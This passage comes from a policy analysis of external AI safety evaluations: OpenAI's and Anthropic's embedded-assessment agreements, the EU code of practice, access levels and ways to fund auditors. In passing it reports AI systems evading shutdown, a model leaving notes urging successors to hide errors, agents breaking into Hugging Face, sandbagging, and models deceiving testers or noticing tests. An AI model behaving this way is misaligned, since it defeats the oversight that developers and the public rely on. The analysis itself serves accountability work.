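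Faculty shares Accenture's conflict of interest, since its parent also helps to promote Anthropic's tools. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" because evaluators are only useful if people trust what they report. Accenture has some reason to be strict, because it would be embarrassed if a model it had recommended misbehaved at its clients' offices. However, this mainly applies to faults that clients would notice, and a model that deceived Anthropic's own researchers might never cause clients any trouble.

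If Anthropic also had to approve Faculty's reports, a reader of a mild report could not tell whether the model was sound, the fee had influenced Faculty, or Anthropic had asked for changes. METR's reports raise fewer of these doubts because METR takes no fee from Anthropic and doesn't need its approval. Faculty could reduce the doubts about its own reports by publishing its contract terms and keeping its evaluators' pay separate from Accenture's other work for Anthropic.

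### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI presented its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four concern alignment and the safeguards around models during training and internal use, which outside pre-release tests rarely cover.

Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. They will look for "subversion", which means a model undermining its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms, and will assess four claims:

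- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, Apollo gets selected unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, flagged behaviours and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. According to UA.News, the training results will also include the available reasoning traces and rewards. This comes close to the training-run assessment Apollo proposed earlier in the year, including the review of how a developer responds to warning signs.

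A single clear case would refute the third claim, but a search that found none would only make it more likely. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, left notes advising its successors to hide errors, so the first claim may need careful wording if it covers that model. If OpenAI used the anti-scheming method from its 2025 study with Apollo to train the models under review, Apollo would partly be judging its own work.

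OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. It can describe how redactions affect its conclusions and list questions it could not assess. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential to the pilot.

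METR's agreement with OpenAI begins with the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts at tasks and see what the monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

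METR can learn a good deal from a single run, because it can follow the same model from checkpoint to checkpoint. It had said in June that a normal evaluation before release could not tell a well-behaved model from one that had learned to avoid detection, and this kind of access should help. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than that. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as its example.

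According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, a period that includes Christmas and New Year. They will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They will see a handful of models with their raw reasoning, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

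Transluce can ask for more access during its work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions, but it cannot publish any results about internal-only models. If it found a serious fault in such a model, the public might therefore never hear of it.

The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee. Its members don't run the company day to day, though the Foundation is closely tied to OpenAI. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

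Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a developer fix its models is different from assessing the developer for the public.

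### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo's rule about conversations with staff is the most unusual term in these agreements. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for two weeks during a training run, for example, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that confirms the claim. Apollo can publish the claim if OpenAI provides the attestation, or if OpenAI declines but Apollo finds its own proof, such as a two-week gap in the monitor's records. Without either, Apollo cannot publish the claim, but it can report that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and how this limits its conclusions.

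The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a false claim in Apollo's report would be hard to withdraw. Journalists can usually deal with this problem by finding a second source, but a second employee probably would not satisfy Apollo's rule, because the evidence would still come from a conversation.

The rule therefore matters most for facts that nobody wrote down, such as why a manager postponed a test. It would matter less if Apollo could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees might have discussed the postponement. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors has access to Slack.

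A refused attestation is also ambiguous. If Apollo reports that OpenAI declined three, readers won't know whether the engineers were wrong or OpenAI was avoiding embarrassing admissions. Apollo could make the refusals more informative by naming the subject of each, if OpenAI lets it.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people. If anybody else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee therefore can't approach Apollo to report a problem in confidence. Employees who remember why OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his two colleagues may be reluctant to try. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and have a way to get company statements about what they learn informally.

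### The terms side by side

The entries for Anthropic come from Reuters' account of its announcement. The others come from announcements by OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce, some of which thezvi quotes at length. A dash marks a term that these accounts do not cover.

| Agreement | Staff and length | Subject | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people | Risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices | No customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly |
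| Anthropic and SecureBio | — | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert controls and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees | Two reports; redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; attestation or proof for staff conversations |
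| OpenAI and METR | — | Misalignment in the largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring, if agreed | One run in the first phase | — |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Editorial control with redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | Model internals during training | — | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

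### Do the agreements keep the promises?

OpenAI's agreements do not provide the employee-like access that Altman promised. Transluce states that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx observed that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that a job would be strange if it let an employee speak only to approved colleagues. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. All three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from that commitment, and say their structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

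Mowshowitz accepts that all four agreements are worth having, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. He objects that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge. He also points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This gap is serious because the Anthropic agreement does cover practices, and because a model can pass every alignment test while the company ignores warnings.

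OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Starting small makes some sense because neither side has done this before and because attackers target evaluators, as METR's security incidents showed. OpenAI may also have legal worries. That week, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, and anything evaluators publish about such incidents could become evidence.

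Anthropic's agreement with METR weakens the argument that OpenAI's limits are necessary. Anthropic's trade secrets are just as valuable as OpenAI's, yet it gave METR access close to that of its own risk teams while keeping model architecture off limits. OpenAI could reasonably want to see how that works out before copying it, though Altman had set no such condition in September.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say over much of what is being investigated. By that standard, METR's work at Anthropic would not fully qualify either, because Anthropic chose METR and decided what was off limits. The standard is a fair test of whether work is "independent", but it does not help a reader tell a good arrangement from a poor one.

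Evaluators have gained most in what they can publish, and the change is recent. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each group worked under escort on devices that never left the building, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own authority, and had not verified its claim to have fixed the weaknesses they found. Three months after the test ended, Apollo and Transluce had the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

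Evaluators have gained much less control over the decisions that come before any report. OpenAI and Anthropic still choose the evaluators, agree to the scope and decide whether to renew. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". Short pilots add to this concern because a developer can let one lapse without giving a reason. That makes the open letter's third demand, protection from retaliation, the hardest to meet. If OpenAI grants Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, on the promised broader terms after a critical first report, evaluators will have some evidence that they can be candid without losing access.

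### Reports so far

As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included no report from OpenAI's four agreements, and Transluce had not yet started work. METR had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since Anthropic announced its terms. The first, on misalignment, came out on 20 October, five days after the announcement, so METR must have done most of the work before then. The second, on the risks of automating AI research, came out on 5 November and is probably the report that Boise State Public Radio credits with raising concern about how close leading companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI on its own.

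Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January. Apollo did not give a start date for its four months, but its second report is very unlikely to appear before mid-March 2027.

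## What would let evaluators work without the developer's goodwill?

The autumn agreements gave evaluators more freedom to publish, but OpenAI and Anthropic still decided whom to admit and for how long. Evaluators can avoid depending on that decision by testing models that anyone can buy. Lawmakers could require developers to give evaluators access, or somebody other than the developer could choose and pay the evaluator. Each approach eases some, but not all, of the limits on time, model version, reasoning and publication.

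### Testing public models without permission

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether leading models would let users turn them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 usually evaded a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. Palisade needed no agreement with either company and no approval to publish. It could also compare named competitors, which METR avoided doing in its report on internal models.

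Other researchers could check the result just as freely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test and told three leading models exactly how to comply with the shutdown. The models stopped resisting, even when the team said a more capable system would replace them. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish a task under unclear instructions, and gives little support to the idea that they wanted to survive.

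Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that one study of one task is weak evidence for general conclusions, and that only Grok 4 still resisted often after Palisade told the models to allow shutdown. He is right that the experiment does not show how a model would behave if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. But Grok 4 is a product on sale, and it is useful to know that it disobeyed a direct instruction in most runs.

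This dispute also shows what outsiders miss when they cannot read a model's reasoning. The DeepMind team read the reasoning of Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model was trying to complete its task. With OpenAI's models, the team changed the instructions and watched what the models did. Those tests can show which instructions matter, but they give weaker evidence of why a model disobeyed in a particular run.

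Evaluators do not need the developer's goodwill to study models with public weights, since anyone can read these models' reasoning and examine their activations. However, the findings may not hold for closed models trained differently.

Evaluators can test a public model for as long as they can afford to, but METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of free credits, which an uninvited evaluator would have to buy. Developers also withdraw old models. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend stable access to a model even after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests.

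The version problem mostly disappears, because outsiders test the model that people use. But they cannot compare it with earlier snapshots, so they cannot tell whether training removed a fault or taught the model to hide it.

Developers may also see the tests. Most research on deeper access focuses on protecting the developer's secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne, argues that evaluators need privacy too, because without it their independence and results are hard to trust fully. A developer that kept an evaluator's prompts could train its next model on them. It could also learn of a damaging result before the evaluator announced it and prepare a reply. Evaluators of a public model can reduce these risks by using ordinary accounts that don't identify them.

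### Terms of use and safe harbours

Anyone who uses a public model accepts the developer's terms of use, which commonly forbid bypassing safeguards or reverse-engineering the model. Some safety tests require doing so. Tests like Palisade's, in which researchers give a model a task and watch what it does, are less likely to break these rules. A researcher who tries to extract a model's hidden reasoning runs a greater risk that the developer will close the account or threaten to sue.

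*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "targeted safe harbors", which would protect people who do safety research or audits in good faith and follow established best practices. The protection should also avoid a "liability gap", in which someone harmed by a researcher has no remedy.

A developer could offer such protection itself, but it could also withdraw the offer, so only a law would make researchers independent of its goodwill. The law would need to prevent account closures as well as lawsuits, because a researcher whose account was closed could not continue. Even then, researchers would not be entitled to see reasoning that the developer hides from every customer.

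It also would not help with models that developers use only inside the company. Outsiders cannot buy access to these models and may not know that they exist. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, only OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents' messages to each other, and METR could read them only because OpenAI invited it to.

### What the EU's code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, the code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with these duties. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a ready-made way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show this some other way.

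The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers scheming fairly directly. Companies that sign must assess the risk of people losing control of a model. They should consider propensities such as misalignment with human intentions, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and collusion with other models. Their tests must also minimise the risk that the model deceives the testers, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

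In addition to their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model. There are two exemptions.

A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. The new model must score at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks and must not create materially different risks. It must also have no known difference from the reference model, such as in its propensities, that would be expected to raise the risk materially. A developer's new flagship will usually score higher than its predecessors, so this exemption matters mostly for smaller models and updates.

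For those models, the rule is partly circular, because the developer decides whether it knows of a relevant difference in propensities, and outside testing is one way to discover one. Suppose a developer retrains a cheap model to be more persistent, and the model becomes more deceptive while its benchmark scores stay the same. If the developer's own tests miss the change, the model could qualify for the exemption and no outsider would test it.

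A company is also exempt if it searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. If the company uses this exemption, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few groups can test for scheming, so if several developers planned releases for the same month, some might truthfully report that no qualified evaluator was available.

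The code defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and is free from the developer's control when it reaches conclusions. A group that relied on one developer's fees for its income would presumably not qualify. It is less clear how the definition applies to Apollo, which charges developers but has other income, or to METR, which takes no fees but uses free credits. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office, which supervises these models, planned a workshop on evaluators' independence and qualifications for 15 July 2026, a year after the code appeared.

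On three of the usual limits, the code gives evaluators more than most have received:

- Evaluators should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most of them.
- They should get the versions with the fewest safeguards. This helps them find hidden capabilities, but the version need not be the final one.
- They should get reasoning traces, activations and relevant training data, "as appropriate".

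The code's section on outside evaluation does not mention publication. It requires evaluators to protect commercially confidential information and leaves other terms to their contract with the developer. However, signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model, and one of the measures on these reports covers external reports. A regulator might therefore learn of a finding that the public could not read. This would be an improvement on OpenAI's published contract excerpts, which have no exception for voluntary warnings to a regulator.

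Under the code, signatories also may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission.

Even so, the code imposes a duty on developers without giving any particular evaluator a right. The developer still runs the search, appoints the evaluator and negotiates the contract. If it prefers a consultancy to Apollo, Apollo cannot demand access.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a right of access, although it covers online platforms and search engines. A national authority vets researchers, and a very large platform must then give them the data they need for their project. The platform can ask the authority to change the request to protect security or trade secrets, but it does not choose the researchers. A similar system for AI would let a regulator approve an evaluator that the developer would rather avoid.

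Internal models are another gap. The code counts a developer's own use of a model as use, so it can cover internal risks from a model that is also on the market. But a recital of the AI Act excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model that helps its researchers.

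### Turning "appropriate" access into levels

The code leaves "appropriate" access open to interpretation. It recognises three standards: accepted best practice, the state of the art, and innovative methods that go beyond it. Charnock and colleagues turn these into three access levels, summarised below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
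| AL1 | Black-box queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, and the ability to switch filters off | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about the developer's own tests, and how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, control over sampling, and the safety filters' responses | AL1, plus tool settings and detailed testing methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
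| AL3 | AL2, plus activations, gradients and more flexible fine-tuning | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger changes or when a release decision depends on the result.

Charnock and colleagues infer part of AL1 from the code's rules on monitoring after release, which require signatories to give outsiders reasoning traces and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. They argue that developers should also share this material before release, because the costs and security risks would be similar. A developer could object that details of an unreleased model are worth more to a competitor, though OpenAI has already shared raw traces with METR before release.

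Most of the documented engagements would not reach even AL1, because their testing windows were well short of 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues still think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach. They consider it unlikely to pose significant security risks, and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to deal with any that remain. Developers have already provided several of its components. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, details of how these worked and a record of known weaknesses.

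The levels are one group's reading of the code and do not bind the AI Office. Charnock and colleagues designed them for tests of dangerous capabilities, so they leave out some evidence that matters for assessing scheming. Even AL3 does not include the rewards a developer used in training or a record of how it responded to signs of deception. Apollo needs this information to judge whether training removed a fault or hid it.

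The taxonomy also leaves out publication, so a developer could give an evaluator AL3 access and still have the right to block its report. Anthropic's three tiers combine access with publication rights, but Anthropic decides who belongs in each.

Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, as a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristic they are testing. It also recommends giving them system prompts, information about training, the developer's own test results and any relevant known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to do so too.

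A standard like this saves time in negotiations and could strengthen evaluators' bargaining position. A developer can replace an evaluator that insists on 20 business days with one that accepts five, but if every qualified evaluator insists, it has to choose between a proper evaluation and none. Under the EU code, a developer that offered too little time could hardly argue that it had made an adequate effort to find an evaluator. But evaluators have this advantage only while they keep to the standard, and a newcomer seeking its first contract has a strong reason to accept less.

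### American law and the government institutes

American law has required less than the EU code. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The Act therefore helps the public compare developers, but an evaluator's time, access and right to publish still depend on its contract with the developer.

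Government evaluators have no legal right of access to models either. UK AISI and US CAISI test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. As public bodies, they do not need developers' fees, but they still do not get long to test. Neither had more than a week with Claude Opus 4.6.

Governments have more influence than a non-profit, since they make laws and buy software. For example, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. But governments also want their own AI companies to succeed, so a government institute might face political pressure to be lenient where a non-profit would face commercial pressure. A legal right to test and publish would protect the institute from a developer's refusal, but not from pressure by its own ministers.

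### The pollution audits of Gujarat

Laws on access would still leave evaluators afraid of losing future work. The best evidence on how to reduce that fear comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system over two years with the state's environmental regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories in the new system. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

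Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn about violations.

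The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. It does show that auditors from the same market can report much more honestly when the company they inspect no longer chooses and pays them.

### What carries over to AI

| Change in Gujarat | Possible equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | A regulator or neutral body assigns an evaluator to each model | There are few qualified evaluators, and the developer must admit whoever is chosen |
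| Fixed fee from a central pool | Developers pay into a common fund | For some evaluators, access matters more than fees |
| Repeated measurements | A second evaluator repeats some of the tests | Results vary with the scenarios and the version of the model |
| Pay for accuracy | A bonus when later evidence supports the findings | The truth may take years to emerge, or never emerge |

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditors and how they were paid, but the auditors already had access because factories had to undergo audits. An AI developer without such a legal duty could refuse a randomly chosen evaluator. Reforming payment therefore depends on a law, or on developers agreeing in advance to accept whoever is assigned to them.

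Changing who pays would make little difference to METR, which already refuses fees from developers. METR admits it wants good relationships with them for the sake of access, and money from a common fund would not remove that motive. Apollo, which does most of its system-card work for OpenAI, would probably benefit more, because if evaluators were assigned at random, a harsh report on one model would not reduce its chance of testing the next.

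Random assignment has a drawback, because evaluators get better with experience of a developer's models, as Apollo did with o3's reasoning. One compromise would be to assign each evaluator to a developer for a fixed period, such as two years, that the developer could not cut short. The evaluator could then build knowledge without having to please the developer to keep the work.

Independent evaluations also need steady funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund started by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A common fund would make it harder for one developer to punish a critic by withholding fees.

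But developers as a group would still have influence over the fund if their own association ran it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments only "in appropriate contexts", and a fund it controlled might apply the same qualification. A separate board would have to choose the evaluators and decide what to test.

Tests of AI behaviour are harder to repeat than pollution tests. A second technician can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but how often a model deceives depends on the scenario and on whether the model recognises the test. UK AISI and Apollo got very different impressions of how often Claude Opus 4.6 remarked that it was being tested, though neither was dishonest.

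Suppose softening a bad finding brings an evaluator a benefit G, such as another contract. Somebody rechecks a share c of all reports, and a recheck exposes softening with probability h. An evaluator that is caught loses L. The evaluator gains on average from softening only if G is greater than c × h × L.

If reviewers recheck one report in five and always detect softening, the loss from being caught must be more than five times the benefit of softening to deter it. If rechecks detect softening only 30% of the time, the loss must be about 17 times the benefit. Rechecking two reports in three would restore the original deterrent, but it would take far more work from the few people able to do it.

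Once a model is on sale, a second evaluator can, without the developer's help, repeat tests that score the model's actions and compare the results with the published report. This would expose an evaluator that had played down a common fault in the released model, but not one that had played down a fault in an earlier snapshot, because the second evaluator couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the fault before release.

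### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a broader system in which auditors check a company's safety claims and practices as well as its models. They want audits to cover models used only internally, the security of company information and how managers make safety decisions. The paper has more than forty authors, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who might get more work under such a system. Not every author endorses every claim.

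The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation.

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all leading models.
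- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller view of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- AAL-3 takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company itself. It is not yet feasible either.

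AALs and the access levels of Charnock and colleagues measure different things. An evaluator might have white-box access to a model and still have to trust the company's account of how its staff use the model. METR's 2026 arrangement with Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than most earlier work is, because it covers company practices and gives METR access to internal systems. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI covers a handful of models and selected tests, so it is probably closer to AAL-1.

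The levels would help readers interpret a report. "We found no evidence of sabotage" means much less from an auditor who saw only what the company selected than from one who could search its records. A standard label would make the difference visible to people who don't read the methods section, but a company could advertise the label and omit the findings.

Brundage and colleagues also address the limits on how long auditors have and which version of a model they test. They recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when those no longer hold. For example, a finding about a snapshot could expire if the developer continued to train the model. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and automated monitoring would cover things that change quickly. Auditors would then depend less on a few days of testing before each launch.

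Secret evidence is harder to deal with. One suggestion is to let a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another is to have an AI system analyse information too sensitive to share and give auditors the results. The auditors would then have to trust that system, which would be a problem if the developer had built it and the audit was about whether the developer's models deceive people.

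Companies could be allowed to correct factual errors in a report but not to influence its conclusions. The public might get a redacted version, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators read the full text. This resembles Transluce's agreement to send its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This arrangement would be stronger if the law also required the full report to go to a regulator, because a board may share the company's interest in keeping bad news quiet.

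Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their independence by disclosing their financial relationships and waiting before moving between audit work and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

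They recommend a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the American board that inspects the auditors of public companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the earlier calculation, this could increase L, the loss to an evaluator that softens its findings, because an evaluator that lost its accreditation would lose all its work, whereas an angry developer could take away only the work it provides.

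Company audits also show that clients can keep paying their auditors if the law requires audits and somebody inspects the auditors. This may be easier to achieve than a central pool. But clients would still choose their auditors, so the inspections would have to be good enough to catch auditors who win clients by being lenient.

None of this works unless developers have a reason to take part. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits a condition of buying AI systems, with particularly strong requirements for health and defence. They also want governments to settle how insurance covers AI risks, and to require the leading developers they buy from to have explicit cover. An insurer that has to pay for a model's failures has a reason to want an honest audit. A developer that refused an audit could lose customers or pay more for cover. But these incentives mostly apply to products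 a developer sells, so access to a model it keeps for its own research would still depend on its consent unless a law required that access.
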